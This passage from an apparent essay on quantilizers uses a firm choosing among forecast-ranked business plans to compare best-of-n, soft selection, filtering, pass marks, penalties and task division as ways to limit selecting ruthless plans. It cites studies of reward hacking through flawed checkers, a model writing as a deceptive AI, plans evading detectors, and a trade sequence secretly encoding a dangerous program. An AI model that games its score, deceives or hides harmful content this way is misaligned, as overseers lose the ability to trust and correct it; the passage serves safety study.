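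Their analysis of individual decisions is more convincing. With noisy positions, they considered only the proposals that the verifier predicted to be safe and took the one with the most progress. This choice was unsafe in 95 decisions when there were five proposals and in 161 when there were 75. The firm would have the same problem if it filtered its plans with a detector that some ruthless plans can evade, since a larger pool gives it more chances to find one that evades it.

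Khattar and colleagues also tried soft selection among 75 proposals. With moderate settings, safe completion rose from 48.7% to 53.0% when the simulated arm responded too weakly, and from 47.8% to 52.2% when it responded too strongly. Violations fell by two to three percentage points in both cases. With noisy positions, safe completion improved by only about one point. The softest setting lost most of the benefit of selection.

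These gains are uncertain because each setting had only 600 runs, so a difference of four points could be due to chance. The best setting also differed between errors, so an operator who doesn't know what is wrong with the score can't choose it in advance. Changing the weights of safety and progress helped slightly when the arm responded too strongly, but reduced safe completion from 54.2% to 48.8% when it responded too weakly.

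*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) uses up to 512 draws from a language model to compare soft selection with a penalty that lowers the scores of unfamiliar responses. Quality declined less with the penalty than with the soft methods, and combining the two was about as stable as using the penalty alone.

Softer selection also lacks the quantilizer's guarantee. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* describes an agent with many actions, of which one leads to an honest state and all the others to a corrupt state with a slightly higher observed reward. Softmax almost always ends up in the corrupt state because it chooses among actions, whereas a quantilizer that chooses between the two states picks each half the time. Soft best-of-n is safer than softmax over all actions because it chooses only among n plans drawn from the base, so it can't pick any plan more than n times as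 often as people propose it. Ordinary best-of-n has the same limit, so the firm can't use softer selection to justify more draws unless it has measured the effect on its own plans.

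## What to change when no quantile is both safe and useful

In the concentrated pool, a firm that needs an average gain of 3.5 percentage points of market share has no usable quantile. Picking from the best 3.6% of plans would achieve that gain, but 1.9% of those plans are ruthless, almost twice the firm's tolerance. So the firm has to change the plans in the base, the part of the ranking the system picks from, the score, or the size of the task.

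### Removing ruthless plans from the base

The most direct remedy is to delete ruthless plans before the system ranks the rest. A filter that catches eight of the ten lowers p from 0.1% to 0.02%, so the bound allows q = 2% instead of 10%. The top group's average score then rises from 1.75 to 2.42 standard deviations, and its average forecast gain from 3.0 to about 3.8 points, which meets the firm's requirement.

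Under the bound, q* is p/ε times the fraction of ruthless plans that the filter misses, so a filter that missed one in ten would allow q = 1%.

If the firm goes below that limit, its risk depends on which plans the filter misses. Every quantile would be within tolerance if the missed plans were at ranks 720 and 2,600. If both missed plans were in the top 100, a quantilizer with q = 1% would still pick a ruthless plan 2% of the time. The firm should expect something closer to the second case, because the best-scoring ruthless plans may fool both reviewers and the filter.

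False alarms reduce capability if they remove good plans. Bold plans can look ruthless, so the filter might also delete half of the legitimate plans in the top 1,000. With two ruthless plans left, the firm still has to pick from 200 plans, but those now come from roughly the best 400. The average score falls to 2.15 and the average gain to just under 3.5 points, so the firm narrowly misses its requirement.

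If a language model supplies the plans, the firm can also change the prompt. *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, a forum post, suggests telling the model to write as a good person who wants to accomplish the task. According to the post, however, the model may instead write as someone who wrongly believes he is good, which fits the prompt equally well. With enough draws, the model might even write as a deceptive AI pretending to be a good and very capable person.

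Asking for an "extremely capable" person as well should improve the plans, but according to the post, it also makes bad outcomes more likely. If the new wording doubles the ruthless share to 0.2%, q* rises from 10% to 20% and the firm loses 0.35 standard deviations of selection, so the change is worthwhile only if it improves the average plan by more than that.

One reply to the post describes feeding a model's outputs back into its training so that its ordinary output improves over time. This can lower the firm's effective q even though the setting stays at 10%. If the firm trains a model on the top 10% of plans and then picks from the top 10% of that model's output, it is picking from the top 1% of the original base, assuming the model copies perfectly. In the concentrated pool, 6% of those plans are ruthless. The firm therefore has to count the ruthless plans again after every round of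 training.

### Skipping the very top of the ranking

Six of the ten ruthless plans in the concentrated pool rank in the top 100, so the firm could leave out the top 100 and pick from ranks 101 to 1,000. Only three of those 900 plans are ruthless, so the chance of picking a ruthless plan falls from 0.9% to 0.33%. The average score falls by only 0.1 standard deviations.

| The system picks from ranks | Chance of a ruthless plan | Worst case over all rankings | Average score | Average forecast gain |
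|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1,000 | 0.9% | 1% | 1.75 | 3.0 points |
| 101 to 1,000 | 0.33% | 1.1% | 1.65 | 2.9 points |
| 101 to 1,100 | 0.3% | 1% | 1.61 | 2.8 points |
| 101 to 400 | 0.67% | 3.3% | 1.98 | 3.3 points |

The worst case becomes slightly worse because the system spreads the same total probability over fewer plans. Each plan from rank 101 to 1,000 becomes 11.1 times as likely as in the base, instead of ten times, and all ten ruthless plans could be among them. The firm can restore the 1% limit by extending the range to rank 1,100, but that lowers the average score again.

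Taylor's quantilizer doesn't trim the top because her theorem is for operators who know only how much harm a plan in the base does on average. They have no reason to expect the harm to be in the top 100 plans rather than the next 900, so trimming would give up the best-scoring plans for nothing in return.

Trimming reduces the risk only if ruthless plans are more common among the plans the firm skips than among those it keeps. In the concentrated pool, they make up 6% of the skipped plans and 0.33% of the rest. If ruthless plans scored only one standard deviation higher than ordinary ones, skipping the top 100 would reduce the chance of drawing a ruthless plan from 0.39% to 0.33%, which hardly justifies the loss. If ruthless plans held ranks 400 to 409, skipping the top 100 would increase that chance from 1% to 1.1%.

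A firm that has read its top plans can delete the ruthless ones it finds. Trimming is more useful when the system draws new plans for every task, nobody has time to read them, and earlier samples from the same base show where ruthless plans tend to rank. Even then, picking from ranks 101 to 400 yields 3.3 points on average, which is below the firm's requirement.

The extreme version is to always take the plan at one fixed rank, such as the plan that beats 99% of the others. If the firm knew exactly how the forecast's errors were distributed, it could calculate the best rank and would not need to choose at random. But small mistakes about the most extreme errors can change the best rank a lot, and this rule has no useful guarantee when the calculation is wrong.

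### Scoring pass or fail

If the firm ranks plans by forecast gain, every extra point counts in a plan's favour, and some of the largest gains come from blackmail or sabotage. The firm could instead set a target and give every plan that reaches it the same score. If the system breaks ties at random, in proportion to the base distribution, it picks from all the plans that pass, and reducing q below the pass rate doesn't change the odds of picking each one.

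About 400 of the firm's plans have a forecast gain of at least 3 points, and in the concentrated pool eight of them are ruthless. With a pass mark of 3 points, the chance of picking a ruthless plan is therefore 2% at every q up to 4%. Without the pass mark, it is 6% at q = 1% and 30% at q = 0.1%.

However, 2% is still too high. To reach 1%, the firm would have to lower the pass mark to about 2.5 points, where 900 plans pass. Those are the same plans that an ordinary quantilizer picks from at q = 9%, so the pass mark does not widen the usable range. Its advantage is that the system can't become more ruthless if someone later reduces q or increases the number of draws in best-of-n.

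A pass-or-fail score gives no useful protection if too many of the successful plans are already ruthless. In the ten-chain campaign where blackmail wins every later chain, 17% of the successful plans are ruthless, so the score holds the risk at 17%.

A pass mark may also change what employees propose. In a ranking, an employee could move a plan ahead of a colleague's by adding a bribe to it. With a pass mark, an employee whose honest plan would pass gains nothing by adding one, but employees whose honest plans would fail still have a reason to cheat.

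Training on pass-or-fail rewards has a similar effect, at least in theory. *Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026) starts from a known result about a model that maximizes its pass rate minus a penalty for moving away from the original model. At the optimum, any two answers to a question that get the same reward keep their original odds relative to each other. So if a flawed checker accepts some wrong answers, they make up the same share of the accepted answers to each question as they did before training, however weak the penalty.

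Actual training didn't preserve these odds. Li and colleagues trained a very small model on 64 single-digit multiplication problems, using a checker that accepted the correct answer and one wrong answer to each. Before training, wrong answers made up about 13% of the accepted ones. After training, the share was 2.5% when each wrong answer passed on only one problem. When the same wrong answer passed on every problem, the share averaged 16%, but varied so much between runs that the rise could be due to chance. With larger training steps, that share rose by about 60 percentage points.

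The difference arises because one model handles all the problems. When a wrong answer passes on one problem, training makes the model more likely to give it on the others too, and when it fails on one, less likely. When each problem had its own copy of the model, the number of problems on which a wrong answer passed no longer mattered. A strong enough penalty also restored the original odds, but it reduced accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1% where training had been suppressing wrong answers.

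The model had only about 100,000 parameters, so the percentages are unlikely to apply to a large language model. The firm can avoid the problem by drawing plans from a fixed model and picking among those that pass, which preserves the odds exactly. If the firm instead trains a model on the passing plans, a trick that works for many tasks could spread.

A firm that measures the ruthless share of passing plans should do so separately for each task. Suppose half of the plans for an easy task pass, and 0.1% of those are ruthless. For a hard task, 1% of the plans pass, and 10% of those are ruthless. With 10,000 plans for each task, 15 (about 0.3%) of the 5,100 passing plans are ruthless. But if a system chooses one passing plan at random for each task, the chance that a chosen plan is ruthless averages about 5%, because the hard task counts as much as the easy one.

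### Softer selection that levels off

Engineers who use best-of-n have to limit the number of draws, because the risk keeps growing with n. In *Privacy Without Regret*, Jain, Bhattad and Chowdhury (2026) remove this growth by adding random noise to each score before taking the highest. The noise is also meant to protect the people whose judgements trained the scoring model, by hiding how much any one person's data affected the choice. With the kind of noise they use, the method is equivalent to softmax selection among the n draws, where each draw's chance is proportional to e^(score/σ) and σ is the scale of the noise.

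As n grows, ordinary best-of-n picks answers with increasingly inflated scores. With noise, the average inflation approaches a fixed limit, which is s²/σ if the scoring errors are normally distributed with standard deviation s.

Jain and colleagues compared best-of-n with its noisy version, using 4,096 draws per question. With a weak scoring model, best-of-n reduced accuracy on school mathematics problems by 5.2% relative to the base model, while the noisy version left it about the same. With a better scoring model, best-of-n increased accuracy by 7.6% and the noisy version by 6.9%. The noise therefore prevented most of the damage from a bad score and gave up little of the gain from a good one.

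But a finite limit can still be far above the firm's tolerance. The next table compares the limits for an unlimited number of draws with a quantilizer that has the same average score. It uses the earlier model in which ruthless plans score 2.6 standard deviations higher than ordinary ones, because that model closely reproduces the concentrated pool.

| Noise, σ, in standard deviations of the score | Average score | Ruthless share with softmax | Ruthless share with a quantilizer |
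|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.4% | 0.1% |
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.3% | 0.3% |
| 0.5 | 2.4 | 15% | 3% |

Softmax does worse because the weight it gives a plan grows exponentially with the plan's score, and ruthless plans are most common at the highest scores. To stay within the 1% tolerance, the firm would have to accept an average score of about 0.9, compared with 1.8 for the quantilizer.

A second method from Jain and colleagues comes closer. It gives no weight to answers that score below a cutoff, and above the cutoff the weight rises linearly with the score. Without the privacy noise, this method would reach an average score of about 1.5 at the same tolerance.

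Softer selection therefore improves on best-of-n with many draws, but it doesn't give the firm a usable range where a quantilizer has none. The right amount of noise is also hard to find because it depends on how large the scoring errors are and how well the base covers good answers. Jain and colleagues point out that operators don't know this coverage in practice.

### Penalizing ruthlessness in the score

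The firm can also lower the scores of ruthless plans, so that fewer of them reach the top. One way is to include in the forecast any lawsuits, lost contracts and prosecutions that come after the first year. Another is to have a detector estimate the probability that each plan is ruthless, then subtract a penalty proportional to that probability. If the full penalty is 3 points of market share, a bold but legitimate plan that the detector rates at 20% loses 0.6 points and can still rank well, whereas a strict filter might have deleted it.

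In the model with a gap of 2.6 standard deviations between ruthless and ordinary plans, a small penalty has little effect. Taking 0.7 points off every ruthless plan narrows the gap to 2 and lowers q* only from 8.9% to 7.0%. Taking off 1.8 points narrows the gap to 1, lowers q* to 0.8%, and raises the average gain to 4.1 points.

That result assumes the detector catches all ten ruthless plans. If it misses two entirely, about 2.2% of the top 0.8% are ruthless, more than double the tolerance. The firm therefore has to read the new top plans before it lowers q.

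A fixed penalty also fails against plans with very large forecast gains. If sabotaging the payment network has a forecast gain of 12 points, the plan still scores 9 after a penalty of 3, while the best honest plan in the pool scores about 5.4. The firm should delete any such plan it recognizes.

Adding a penalty to a quantilizer does not weaken its guarantee, because the penalty only reorders the plans and the bound p/q holds for every order. A maximizer with the same penalty has no such bound.

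When the firm can't correct every flaw in the forecast, it should start with those that affect many tasks. One such flaw might be crediting the firm with all of a rival's customers whenever the rival suspends sales. Li and colleagues tested two ways of correcting a checker, each of which removed the same number of wrongly accepted answers. One removed a wrong answer that passed on every problem, and the other removed wrong answers that each passed on a single problem. After training, the model was 98.7% accurate with the first correction and 90.9% with the second. With larger training steps, the gap grew to 38 percentage points.

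### Dividing the task into smaller choices

Some tasks, such as the ten-chain campaign, have no safe quantile because almost no complete plan succeeds. The firm could instead let the system choose one offer at a time. Half of the honest offers win their chain, so if the forecast can identify them, q = 50% is enough for each choice.

At each step, people act ruthlessly 0.01% of the time, and a quantilizer with q = 50% at most doubles that rate. Over ten steps, the chance of at least one ruthless step is at most 0.2%, compared with 17% when the system picks among complete plans that succeed. The 0.2% limit holds even if blackmail would make every later chain of steps succeed, because it does not depend on why a step scores well.

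Choosing the parts of a plan separately can also increase capability. Suppose a plan has ten parts that contribute equally and independently to the gain, and each part is ruthless 0.01% of the time. The bound then allows q = 10% for each part. The ten choices together raise the gain by about 5.5 standard deviations, measured across complete plans, compared with 1.75 for choosing a complete plan once. Real parts depend on one another, so the actual gain would be smaller.

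These benefits require each part to be ruthless less often than the whole plan. If each part is ruthless 0.1% of the time, ten choices leave no room for selection, as with repeated use.

Dividing a plan into steps also gives up most of the protection against harms that arise only from a combination of steps. Ten choices at q = 50% can make a particular sequence of steps about 1,000 times as likely as it is among people.

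In one thought experiment, a trading system buys or sells one share every minute. Another computer records each purchase as a 0 and each sale as a 1, then runs the record as a program. People buy about as often as they sell, so no single trade is unusual, but a long enough series could encode a dangerous program. Before dividing a task, the firm needs to know that the parts hardly interact, and reviewers have to read the accumulated steps as well as each new one.

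Another proposal is targeted-impact quantilization, a variant by Taylor that MIRI describes. The operators specify a domain where the system must have little impact and allow it more impact elsewhere. The firm might protect the payment network and its rivals' computer systems this way. According to MIRI, the variant may provide more of the benefits of maximization without a proportional increase in harm. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* questions this because the variant seems to lead to the same rule as ordinary quantilization, though the paper acknowledges that its analysis may have missed something.

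### The order to try them in, and when to stop

The firm should begin with the remedies that work under the worst-case bound and leave those that rely on knowing the ranking until later.

1. Filter the base, then have reviewers estimate how many ruthless plans remain. If the firm needs ten choices, reducing the ruthless plans from ten to two allows q = 20% instead of plain imitation.
2. Correct the score and add a penalty. Keep q at the bound until reviewers have read enough of the new top plans to justify a smaller value.
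3. Divide the task if complete successes are rare, the parts hardly interact, and each part is ruthless much less often than a whole plan.
4. Use a pass mark if reaching a target is enough and the ruthless share of the passing plans is within tolerance.
5. Skip the top ranks only if samples from several pools show that ruthless plans are concentrated there.

Softer selection belongs on this list only for a firm that can't replace best-of-n.

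The firm should leave the task to people if the ruthless share of the filtered base, multiplied by the number of choices, still exceeds the firm's tolerance. Even a system that only imitates people would then be too risky. People may propose ruthless plans just as often, but managers can question them and hold them responsible. People may also be the better option when selection adds little or nothing, as in two of Carey's three experiments.

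Disagreement between reviewers is another reason to stop. If two teams read the same top plans and their lists of ruthless ones barely overlap, the firm has no reliable estimate of p or d(q), and it can't tell whether any of the remedies worked.

Finally, the firm should check how the share of ruthless plans changes as it raises its target. In the concentrated pool, 1% of the plans with a forecast gain of at least 2.5 points are ruthless. The share rises to 6% at 3.7 points and 30% at 4.5 points. A firm with a target of 4.5 points should lower it or refuse the task. Having managers choose by the same forecast wouldn't help, because they would be choosing among the same ten plans, three of which are ruthless.
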